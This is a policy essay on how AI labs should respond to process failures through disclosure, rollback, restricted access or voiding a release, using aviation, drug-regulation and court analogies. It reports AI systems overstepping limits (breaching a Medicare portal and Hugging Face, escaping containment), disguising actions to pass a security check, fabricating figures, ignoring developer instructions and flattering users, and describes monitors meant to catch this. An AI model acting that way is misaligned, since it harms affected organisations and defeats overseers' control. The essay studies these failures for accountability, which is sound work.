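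A regulator would probably never have heard about the first six cases if OpenAI had not published them. In one, a model searched public code for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries of the model's work. These reports let other labs look for the same behaviour in their own models. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

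The dates suggest that the targets are still mostly untested. The oldest of the first six cases was from the previous October, so the public learned of it about eleven months later. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for clearing a backlog in a new scheme. The speed at which it publishes new cases will be a better test, but outsiders can only check this if each report says when the incident happened, when staff noticed it and when someone flagged it.

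The scheme is also voluntary, as OpenAI's Kai Chen stressed to Fried and Sabin, and it covers the behaviour of models. A rushed test is staff behaviour, so it might not qualify. OpenAI could extend the scheme to its own process failures with little extra work, since the tracks and the appeal to senior leaders would suit them just as well.

The slowest track affects outsiders most. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government learned of it only in September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He was right to object, because for up to three months the people responsible for the portal could not look for the flaw, check what the agent had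 reached or decide whether to warn patients.

A lab sometimes has good reason to delay publishing such a case, for example to let the victim repair the flaw before anyone else exploits it. But it should still tell the victim as soon as it has reasonable grounds to think that its model got into the victim's systems, and the two should agree on when to tell the public. Neither American state law clearly requires this. They usually wouldn't cover a breach that injured nobody and cost less than a billion dollars, and the reports they require go to state officials, not to the victim.

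### Whether punishment discourages admissions

Labs can argue that they will admit fewer failures if admissions bring penalties and lawsuits. OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Besides the Alabama subpoena, its disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led 15 states to tell it to preserve its documents, as The Next Web reported, and other labs will have noticed. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, so OpenAI could not have kept the whole incident secret.

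Aviation offers better evidence. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA has received more than two million reports. It removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

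Denmark offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that protected air traffic controllers and others who reported their own mistakes. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before. Such a large increase is hard to explain unless fear had kept people quiet. But the law also made reporting compulsory and let the authorities punish people who failed to report, so the protection can't explain the whole increase.

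These schemes mainly protect individuals, but a lab is a company. A controller who reports a mistake gained almost nothing from it, whereas a lab that skips a test gets to market sooner. If admitting the failure later removed every penalty, a lab could skip the test, confess and keep the profit.

Under one FAA programme, airlines that disclose their own violations can avoid fines if they stop the violation and fix its cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft on nearly 60,000 flights without compulsory inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline flew the same aircraft on another 1,451 flights before it finished inspecting them. It later found cracks in several of them. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

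Southwest missed safety checks on some of its planes, admitted it, and kept flying those planes while it caught up. A lab would be doing much the same if it disclosed a rushed test but left its model on full release until the re-test was over. The disclosure programme's rules already required the airline to stop the violation, but the supervisor responsible for enforcing them was too close to the company.

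Current AI laws give labs little reward for admitting failures. Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but that doesn't protect the lab from a penalty. California's law bases the penalty on the severity of the violation, with no stated reduction for a lab that reports itself. A lab that admits breaking its framework in California is therefore supplying evidence against itself, when it might never have faced a case if it had kept quiet.

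The Danish approach of protecting reports and punishing failure to report would suit AI well. A lab that disclosed a process failure on time, before anyone else exposed it, could face a much smaller penalty for the original breach. It should lose that protection if managers deliberately skipped the test, if the same failure happened again, or if the lab left the model on unrestricted release without good reason. The penalty for hiding a failure should be larger than the penalty for the failure. Individual staff who speak up should have stronger protection than the company, because they gain far less from a rushed launch.

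Aviation's practice of withholding names would be harder to copy. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under them, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. With so few companies, anyone in the industry could probably guess which lab an anonymous report described, unless the regulator removed so much detail that nobody could learn from it. Regulators could still withhold staff names, but customers need to know which company's model to stop relying on.

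## Rolling a model back or restricting who can use it

A customer who reads a non-reliance notice can stop using the model, but other people will keep using it, including anyone who hopes to misuse it. Only the lab can restrict everyone's use at once. It can do this within hours for a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

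The lab can roll the model back to an earlier version, or it can restrict access by limiting who can use the model, limiting what they can use it for, or strengthening its safeguards. It can do either temporarily while someone runs the missing tests.

### How a lab withdraws a hosted model

When a lab runs its model on computers it controls, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it can switch everyone to an earlier version without asking them to do anything. It can also keep the current version running and limit what people can do with it. Both measures need some preparation.

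| Measure | What the lab needs in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch traffic to an earlier version | A copy of that version, sound test results for it, and enough computers to run it | The earlier version may have the same dangerous ability, or faults that the update fixed |
| Close access for some users | Reliable information about who its users are | An approved user can misuse the model or lose control of an account |
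| Turn off features, such as running code or browsing the web | Software that lets staff switch off each feature separately | The danger may lie in the model's written answers |
| Add filters that block some requests or answers | Filters that staff have already tried on requests of that kind | Attackers can rephrase their requests |
| Lower usage limits | A way to spot people with several accounts | A single answer may be enough to do harm |

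*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early plan for limiting or withdrawing a released model. The plan divides the work into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Preparation is probably the easiest stage to neglect, since a lab has to do it before anything has gone wrong. An earlier version is of little use if the lab has reassigned its computers to the new model, or if nobody has checked that it still works with the current app. A lab could find such problems by switching a small share of its traffic back to the earlier version every few months as a drill.

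Somebody also needs the authority to order a withdrawal at any hour. Labs' published rules are weak on this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%.

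These scores cover only what the companies have published, and some may have better unpublished arrangements. But OpenAI began writing clearer rules on who could stop a run only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that the gap also exists in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback involved GPT-4o and came about a year after the model's hurried launch. The company has published two accounts of it. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed.

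OpenAI had been updating the model's personality and helpfulness every few months. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and more recent data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from flattering people. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree too much, which researchers call sycophancy.

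Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

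OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against testers' vague unease, and it relied on the numbers. That was understandable, since a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. The update was minor, so a short delay would have done almost no harm.

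The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* describes the model as endorsing harmful ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI staff reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which they did in stages over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On Tuesday, Altman posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Other labs would do well to copy this sequence,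 with a partial fix within hours and a full one soon after.

OpenAI's admissions improved over the week. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that the company "fell short" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but left out the testers' doubts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". The second account, published on May 2, disclosed the doubts and described the decision to launch as "the wrong call". Willison was delighted with it and compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

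The company also promised to change how it approves updates:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to users who volunteer to try them.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

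The first change matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also hard to check, since outsiders rarely hear when a review stops a launch. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

The rollback was quick because millions of people could see that ChatGPT was flattering them, and OpenAI had a familiar version to return to. If a lab skipped a test for biological weapons risks, users would see nothing to complain about. OpenAI also acted because of how the model behaved rather than because it had overruled its testers, so it might have kept the update if users had gone on enjoying the flattery. A lab that wants to catch less visible dangers needs a rule that a serious process failure is enough to trigger a restriction,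 even if no one has complained.

### How OpenAI restored access to a paused model

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work and then had to decide when it was safe to resume. The first case involved a model that only its own staff could use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the model was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often looked for a way around it. It sometimes got past the restrictions meant to contain it, and in one case it disguised what it was doing to get through a security check. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so the company paused access.

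Before restoring the model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks acceptable. Finally, it made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then re-created a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

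These conditions are good because they respond directly to what went wrong. But the replay is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model does not always do the same thing twice and OpenAI itself rated how serious the misses were. In one miss, the model gave a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop in its computing environment, and only a timeout prevented this. OpenAI's low rating may still be fair, since the damage would have been limited to that environment.

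OpenAI uses the episode to argue that labs should generally release a model to a few closely watched users first, learn from what goes wrong and only then expand access, because no set of tests can cover everything that happens in real use. The argument is persuasive for failures that show up early and do little damage, but limited release is a poor way to discover whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

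OpenAI published its account on July 20, awkwardly the same day it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken in. The company had reduced one risk but left another in place. It explained in August that its monitoring had concentrated on staff use and the largest training runs, and did not cover all the other work in which models used tools.

### The slowdown of August 2026

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. On August 7, it also paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously slowed one of its own models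 over cyber risks.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attached different conditions to different kinds of work:

- **Research that runs code written by a model** needed stronger isolation from other systems. A break-in at one point must not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
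- **Training and tests in which models use tools** needed the new monitoring system if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Work on Astra** needed the strictest security, and monitoring whenever the model used tools. Work that didn't yet meet this standard stayed on hold, and safety research was first in line to move to the new systems.
- **The largest planned training run** had to wait for smaller runs, checks on the safeguards and more evidence of alignment, which means evidence that the model behaves as its developers intend and responds to human oversight.

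The first three conditions are fairly specific, and an inspector with access could check whether OpenAI had met them. The last has no stated threshold, so OpenAI could decide for itself when it had been met. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown began, so outsiders cannot check even the two weeks.

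The safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). But OpenAI kept working on products for customers throughout, so it avoided what would probably have been the largest cost.

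OpenAI released the new model as GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a test that its staff wrote, based on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a very large improvement, though it would be more convincing if outsiders had written a second version of the test.

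The figure for Sol raises the question of whether to restrict public use, because Sol was already public and had played a part in the intrusion. OpenAI's August announcement covered research and set no new limits on the public's use of Sol. That may have been reasonable, since the public version has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the hacking test. But it depended on how well those safeguards worked, and OpenAI could usefully have published Sol's score with them on.

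### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced a similar decision about a product already in use, with far more lives at stake. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The plane's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, and a false reading from a single sensor could activate it repeatedly.

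The American regulator, the FAA, began with a partial measure. On November 7 it ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure under certain conditions, and it told Boeing to work on the software (FAA, 2020). The planes kept flying, and on March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

Even then, the agency wanted evidence before acting. On March 12 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. FAA Reaffirms Safety of Boeing 737 Max*, 2019). More than 40 other countries had already taken the plane out of service. The next day, satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the two crashes, and the FAA grounded the plane. That day Boeing (2019) also recommended suspending all 371 of the aircraft worldwide, while stating its "full confidence" in their safety. Boeing's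 example shows labs that a company can support a suspension without admitting that its product is dangerous.

The grounding lasted 20 months, and the FAA attached demanding conditions to the plane's return:

- **Redesign.** Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the plane's nose rises too high, and to leave pilots enough control to overcome it.
- **Renewed certification.** The FAA made every finding on whether the changes met its rules, instead of leaving any to Boeing. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, and a separate board of experts who had played no part in the original approval checked Boeing's proposals.
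- **Pilot training.** Pilots at American airlines had to complete special training before they could fly the plane again.

According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020), the agency also decided to inspect each new plane individually, including those Boeing had built during the grounding.

The review also found problems that had not caused the crashes. Some wires ran too close together to meet the rules, and an extremely rare computer fault could have required a pilot to react quickly. The FAA also decided that a safe flight must not depend on how fast a crew carries out an emergency procedure after a failure of this kind, as it had under the agency's November 2018 measure.

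### Who has to prove what

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted the plane grounded to Boeing, which now had to show that it was safe. The FAA (2021) repeatedly refused to set a date for the plane's return and said it would lift the order only once its experts were satisfied.

After a serious process failure, the people who want to resume full use of a model should have to show that its risks are acceptable. If the tests were missing or invalid, the lab has not shown this, even if the model already has customers. Critics should not have to prove that the model is dangerous, especially as they seldom have access to the evidence.

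An interim restriction should have a deadline for the re-test but no automatic end date. If the restriction expired after a month, the lab could get its model back without re-testing it. A few weeks without incidents should not count as proof that the model is safe.

Before resuming, a lab should have to meet the standard that applied at launch, with tests that work, plus any new condition that the failure has shown to be necessary. It shouldn't have to prove the model safe, which a lab could object is impossible. Boeing had to meet the certification standards, not prove that its plane would never crash. AI has no certification standards as detailed as aviation's, so the lab and its reviewers will have more to argue about. The American regulator also judged whether Boeing had met the standards, whereas OpenAI judged its own readiness to resume. Where officials can't order a withdrawal, a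 lab that wants to be believed should let an outside reviewer decide when it can resume.

The length of the grounding is a poor guide to how long an AI model should be suspended. Labs replace their models so often that a 20-month suspension would usually amount to permanent withdrawal. That might be right for a model proven to be severely dangerous, but most missing tests would take weeks to run.

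### What a withdrawal costs

A business may have spent months adjusting its product to one version of a model. If the lab suddenly switches to another, the product can start giving worse answers or stop working, which may harm the business's customers. In the earlier hospital example, a hasty rollback could cause more immediate harm than the untested model.

Customers would find this easier with more notice and more choice. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user asked for a log of changes and the option to defer or decline updates. A lab can reasonably offer both for routine updates. But its contracts should reserve the right to withdraw a version for safety reasons, because if customers could refuse a rollback, the riskiest users would keep using the version the lab wanted to withdraw. The lab could also keep the previous version running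 for a while after each launch, so that businesses can check that their products would still work after a rollback.

Some users become attached to a model. OpenAI wrote in its second account of the sycophancy case that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had not seen as much a year earlier. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. Users' distress matters, and the lab should explain what is happening and why. But distress is a weak reason to keep a model with an untested severe risk. Attachment can even result from the problem, since some people will like a model more if it flatters them.

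The earlier version may also have faults. It may be easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, or it may lack a security fix that came with the update. OpenAI was already worried about sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, so its rollback returned people to a version that was better but not necessarily free of the problem. If the lab rushed testing on both versions, a rollback may achieve nothing. OpenAI's team was right to choose a fallback version that it had already tested before GPT-4o launched.

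### Restricting only part of the model's use

Partial restriction avoids many of these drawbacks. A lab that has skipped its biology tests can block detailed questions about pathogens while still letting people use the model to write code or translate letters. Because this disrupts less, managers are more likely to agree to it quickly and less likely to argue that the failure was too small to matter. The lab can also keep learning from ordinary use.

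The main objection to restricting access is that the untested risk remains. In the earlier example, a model that passed a rushed test has a 5.3% chance of having a dangerous ability. Removing 90% of its users doesn't change that, but it does lower the chance that someone will find and use the ability. How much lower depends on whom the lab removes. The risk of misuse may fall by far more than 90% if the lab keeps only users whose identity and purpose it has checked, but if it removes people at random, some dangerous ones will probably remain. Even a small, known group is not completely safe, as Anthropic found when a few of its contractors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work.

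In aviation, some partial measures have failed and others have made sense. The revised procedure of November 2018 kept the 737 MAX flying with a faulty design and relied on pilots to cope with it. In April 2021, Boeing found a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power unit on the MAX, and advised airlines to ground only the planes that might have it. That was reasonable because Boeing knew which planes those were and airlines could ground all of them.

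A lab should ask whether it knows which uses of the model the problem affects. If the missing test concerned one subject or feature, the lab can block that subject or feature until the re-test is over. Someone should try to get past the block before the lab relies on it, because otherwise the block is a second untested safeguard. If the lab skipped its tests of whether the model deceives people or exceeds its instructions, the problem could appear in almost any task. Blocking one subject won't contain it, so rolling back to a properly tested version is better. If there is no such version, the lab should withdraw the model from everyone except the people testing it.

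## Treating the release decision as void

When a lab voids a release decision, it treats the decision as never having been valid and has to decide again as it would for an unreleased model. This goes further than withdrawing the model, which a lab can do while still regarding the original decision as sound and expecting to reinstate it once someone has run the missing tests.

The argument for treating a release decision as void is that a procedure can be a condition of the decision. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the release of a model with High capability only if it has adequate safeguards. If nobody ran valid tests of the model's capabilities or safeguards, the lab has not met its own condition for release. The alternative is to let the decision stand, run the tests properly, and add the results to the file.

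If the re-test gives a clear result, both approaches usually lead to the same decision. They differ in what happens before the result arrives and what happens if it is unclear.

| | Keep the decision and repair it | Void the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The model in the meantime** | Stays in use unless someone restricts it | Goes out of use unless someone makes an exception |
| **The question for the lab** | Is there enough reason to withdraw this model? | Would we release this model today? |
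| **If the new tests are inconclusive** | The model stays in use | The model stays out of use |

A lab will find it hard to judge honestly whether to release a model that already has millions of users. American judges have seen the same problem in government agencies. Daugirdas, in the *NYU Law Review*, quotes a 1991 ruling that left some flawed exemptions from an environmental rule in force but told the agency to decide afresh, "without giving preference to the exemptions left in place in the interim". A lab that decides again should likewise give no preference to keeping the model released. It should write new reports, send them to the people who approve any other release, and ignore the money the model has earned since launch.

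No leading AI lab appears to have voided a release in this sense. Governments and courts have much more experience with voiding decisions. In the Daihatsu case, for example, Japan's transport ministry revoked its approval of the three trucks.

### Cancelling a decision or sending it back

American courts face this choice when a federal agency approves something without following the required procedure. The court usually cancels the approval, a remedy called vacatur. It can instead order remand without vacatur, which sends the decision back to the agency to correct but leaves it in force.

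The standard test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1993 case about the fees that the nuclear regulator, the NRC, charged the companies it licensed. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, found that the NRC had not properly justified parts of its fee rule. It left the rule in force anyway, because the NRC could quite possibly supply better reasons, and cancelling the rule would have meant refunding a year's fees that it might never recover. The court weighed two factors:

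- how serious the defect is, and therefore how much doubt there is that the agency made the right choice
- how disruptive it would be to cancel a decision that the agency may soon make again.

The second factor can protect even a nuclear plant's licence. In an earlier case about the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, the same court told the NRC to explain better why it had rejected a complaint about an emergency drill. But according to the NRC, the court left the licence in force to avoid "an immensely disruptive interim status quo".

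The test is easy to apply when both factors favour the same remedy. *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* (2023), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that the test gives little guidance when they conflict, because judges have no common measure for the size of a mistake and the disruption caused by correcting it. The first factor can also support both remedies, since an agency may have made a bad mistake that it could easily put right. An AI release could raise both problems if a lab had skipped an important safety test on a widely used model that is probably safe.

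As a middle course, a court can delay cancelling a flawed rule. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a case in which the D.C. Circuit found fault with a transport security rule but worried about the risks of having no rule. The court delayed the cancellation until the agency either adopted a new rule or told the court that none was needed.

The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) describes a growing dispute over whether a court can cancel a regulation for everyone or only for the people who sued. The dispute matters less for a single permit, and releasing a model is more like granting a permit than issuing a regulation.

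### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir that supplies the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe with drinking water. In early 2017 the US Army Corps of Engineers granted an easement, which is permission to cross the federal land there. The Corps had done a shorter environmental assessment and decided it did not need the full environmental impact statement that the law requires for projects with significant effects. Oil began to flow that June.

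In 2017 the federal district court in Washington found faults in the assessment but left the easement in force while the Corps fixed them, because it thought the Corps could probably justify its conclusions. After more than a year, the Corps still had not answered some serious criticisms from experts. One was that the leak detection system might miss a leak of less than 1% of the flow, which could mean 6,000 barrels a day. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), the court cancelled the easement and ordered the company to empty the pipeline within 30 days.

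The company had warned that it could lose $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021. Judge James Boasberg accepted that a shutdown would hurt the company and the state's oil industry, but he pointed out that the company had knowingly taken much of this risk by carrying on while the case was in court. He also worried that refusing to cancel the approval would encourage other developers to spend heavily early and then claim that it was too late to stop. Boasberg contrasted the case with one about a power line, in which another judge had left a flawed permit in force because hundreds of thousands of people might otherwise have lost reliable electricity.

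A lab's lost revenue should count for much less than harm to a hospital that depends on the model, because the lab, not the hospital, chose to launch it without proper tests.

In January, the D.C. Circuit (2021) upheld the cancellation. The company had argued that the Corps could easily approve the crossing again after completing the full study. The court replied that when an agency skips a fundamental step, the question is whether it can justify skipping it. Otherwise, an agency confident of the result would have little reason to wait for the study.

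But the court reversed the order to empty the pipeline. A shutdown required an injunction, which has its own legal test, and the district court had not made the necessary findings. Without an easement, the pipeline was a trespass on federal land. The Corps had to decide what to do about it, and it let the oil flow. In May 2021 Boasberg refused to grant an injunction because the tribes had not shown that irreparable harm was likely.

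The Corps had expected the full study to take 13 months. It published the final version in December 2025, more than five years after the court cancelled the easement. In May 2026 it granted the easement again with new conditions, including better leak detection, more groundwater monitoring and an outside assessment of the leak detection system. By then the pipeline was carrying about 540,000 barrels a day, according to AP (2026).

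The tribe filed a new lawsuit on October 9 (Dura, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files New Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access*). The tribe argues that the government still underestimates the risk of a rupture and overestimates its ability to contain one (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues to shut down Dakota*). The new easement lasts 25 years, and this year's approvals raised the pipeline's permitted capacity from 570,000 to 1.1 million barrels a day.

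The tribe won the argument about procedure, but the oil never stopped flowing. Boasberg had warned that the Corps and the company would have little incentive to finish the study on time if the easement stayed in force. Cancelling the easement without stopping the oil seems to have given them little more incentive. The tribes also had to show that harm was likely before anyone had fully studied the danger, which put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

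A lab that declares a release void but leaves the model running would be in much the same position as the Corps. The lab therefore needs to restrict or stop the model's use until the new decision is made. The Corps's second decision still had some value, because its new conditions address a weakness that experts had pointed out years before.

### When the work was done badly

A court may be more lenient if the agency did the required study but did it badly. In *Healthy Gulf v. Burgum*, decided in May 2026, the same district court considered a 2023 sale of oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The agency had written an environmental impact statement, but it had used outdated emissions data and ignored a report that an endangered whale lived in more of the Gulf than scientists had thought.

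By the time the court chose a remedy, the agency had done a new analysis and reaffirmed the sale. Judge Amit Mehta took this as strong evidence that the agency would reach the same result, and left the approval in force. Companies had paid almost $250 million for the leases and relied on them for years. Mehta also cited a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *Seven County*, under which a gap in such a study may not require a court to cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might reject the project after filling the gap.

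The environmental groups objected that the new analysis was also flawed, but Mehta left that question "for another day". If a lab could justify a release with later testing, it might rush a test, launch, run a second test of its own design after someone complained, and cite the result as proof that the first decision was right. The second test may be sound, but someone independent should examine it before it counts in the lab's favour.

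The agency and the oil companies had also argued that the new decision left the court with nothing to rule on. Mehta disagreed because the agency had reaffirmed the old approval without replacing it and was still relying on the old study. A lab that reconsiders a release should replace the old decision with one that doesn't rely on the faulty tests.

### Would the outcome have been the same?

English law requires judges to ask a similar question. Since 2015, section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981 has required the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the person complaining would not have been substantially different without the error. Judges can make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. Before 2015, they generally asked whether the same outcome had been inevitable, which is much harder for a public body to show.

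The rule avoids repeating a decision only to reach the same result. Its critics say that it makes judges guess what an official would have done, when Parliament gave that decision to the official. The official's department also holds most of the evidence and has a strong incentive to say that nothing would have changed. Such predictions are also often wrong. Judge Robert Megarry warned in a well-known case from the 1960s that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not".

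The rule would work very badly for severe AI risks. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented models, 100 were dangerous, and a full test would have let 910 through. A lab that had run no valid test could therefore say, correctly, that its model would have had a 91% chance of passing a proper one. If that were enough to uphold the release, almost every lab that skipped its tests could keep its model on the market, even though the tests are meant to find the few models that should not be there.

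The D.C. Circuit handled this better in the pipeline case. The Corps argued that a large spill was very unlikely. The court answered that an agency must consider both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, because otherwise most pipelines and nuclear plants could avoid a full study.

Since 2022, judges in England have been able to delay the cancellation of an unlawful decision or make it apply only to the future. Voiding a release should normally apply only to the future as well, because declaring every past use of a model unauthorised would cause many disputes over contracts without making anyone safer.

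### Medicines approved on unreliable studies

Drug regulators sometimes remove an approval because the evidence behind it was bad, even if the drug may be fine. Synapse Labs, a company in Pune, India, ran studies for manufacturers to show that their generic medicines were bioequivalent to the original drugs, meaning that they release the same amount of active substance in the body. Inspectors found irregularities in the company's data, and in July 2023 Spain asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to review the medicines that depended on its work. More than 400 medicines were affected, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*.

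The agency recommended suspending most of the affected medicines, but a few could stay on the market because other data showed that they were equivalent. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) states that there was "no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness" for any of them. A medicine could be suspended without proof that it was bad, and its company had to produce new evidence of equivalence to lift the suspension. The agency took a similar approach to another testing company, and about 20 medicines stayed on sale because they had adequate data from elsewhere, according to EMA's *Synchron Research Service*.

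The EMA also made an exception for patients who had no good alternative. If a medicine was critical in a particular country, the authorities there could postpone its suspension for up to two years, but the manufacturer had to submit new data within one year. The national authorities decided which medicines were critical, so a manufacturer could not exempt its own product.

This is the best example to follow for voiding an AI release. It removes approvals that lack valid evidence, keeps those with sound evidence from another source, and gives critical users more time while still requiring the manufacturer to do the new tests. However, it took ten months from the start of the review to the legally binding decision in May 2024, and an AI lab might have replaced its model by then. A lab would therefore need to restrict use of the model when the review begins.

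The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a milder course in June 2024. It let generics that relied on Synapse's studies stay on the market but changed their rating to show that their makers had not proved them interchangeable with the original drugs. This is close to a non-reliance notice, because it withdrew a finding but left the product on sale.

The FDA has a tougher tool, the Application Integrity Policy, for companies it no longer trusts. It adopted the policy in 1991, after generic drug makers had submitted false data and some had bribed FDA staff. If a company shows a pattern of conduct that raises serious doubts about its data, the FDA can stop reviewing its pending applications until it has checked whether they are valid. The company normally has to pay for a credible internal review, often by outside consultants, and carry out a plan to correct what went wrong. FDA procedures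 cover unreliable data from a pattern of careless errors as well as fraud.

In February 2009 the FDA accused the drug maker Ranbaxy of falsifying data at a plant in India and applied the policy to that plant. It had already blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs, and it now stopped reviewing applications that relied on the plant's data. But it did not cancel existing approvals all at once, and it advised patients to keep taking their medicines because it had found no evidence of a health risk.

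An AI version would bar a lab with a record of invalid tests from releasing its next model until outsiders had checked its methods. This would disrupt few existing users but still hurt the lab, which depends on regular launches. It would not affect the model already in use, so a lab with one serious failure and no such record should void that model's release instead.

### Orders to delete a model

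The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies destroy their models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition without properly asking them. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models it had built with them. A year later the FTC reached a similar settlement with the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent.

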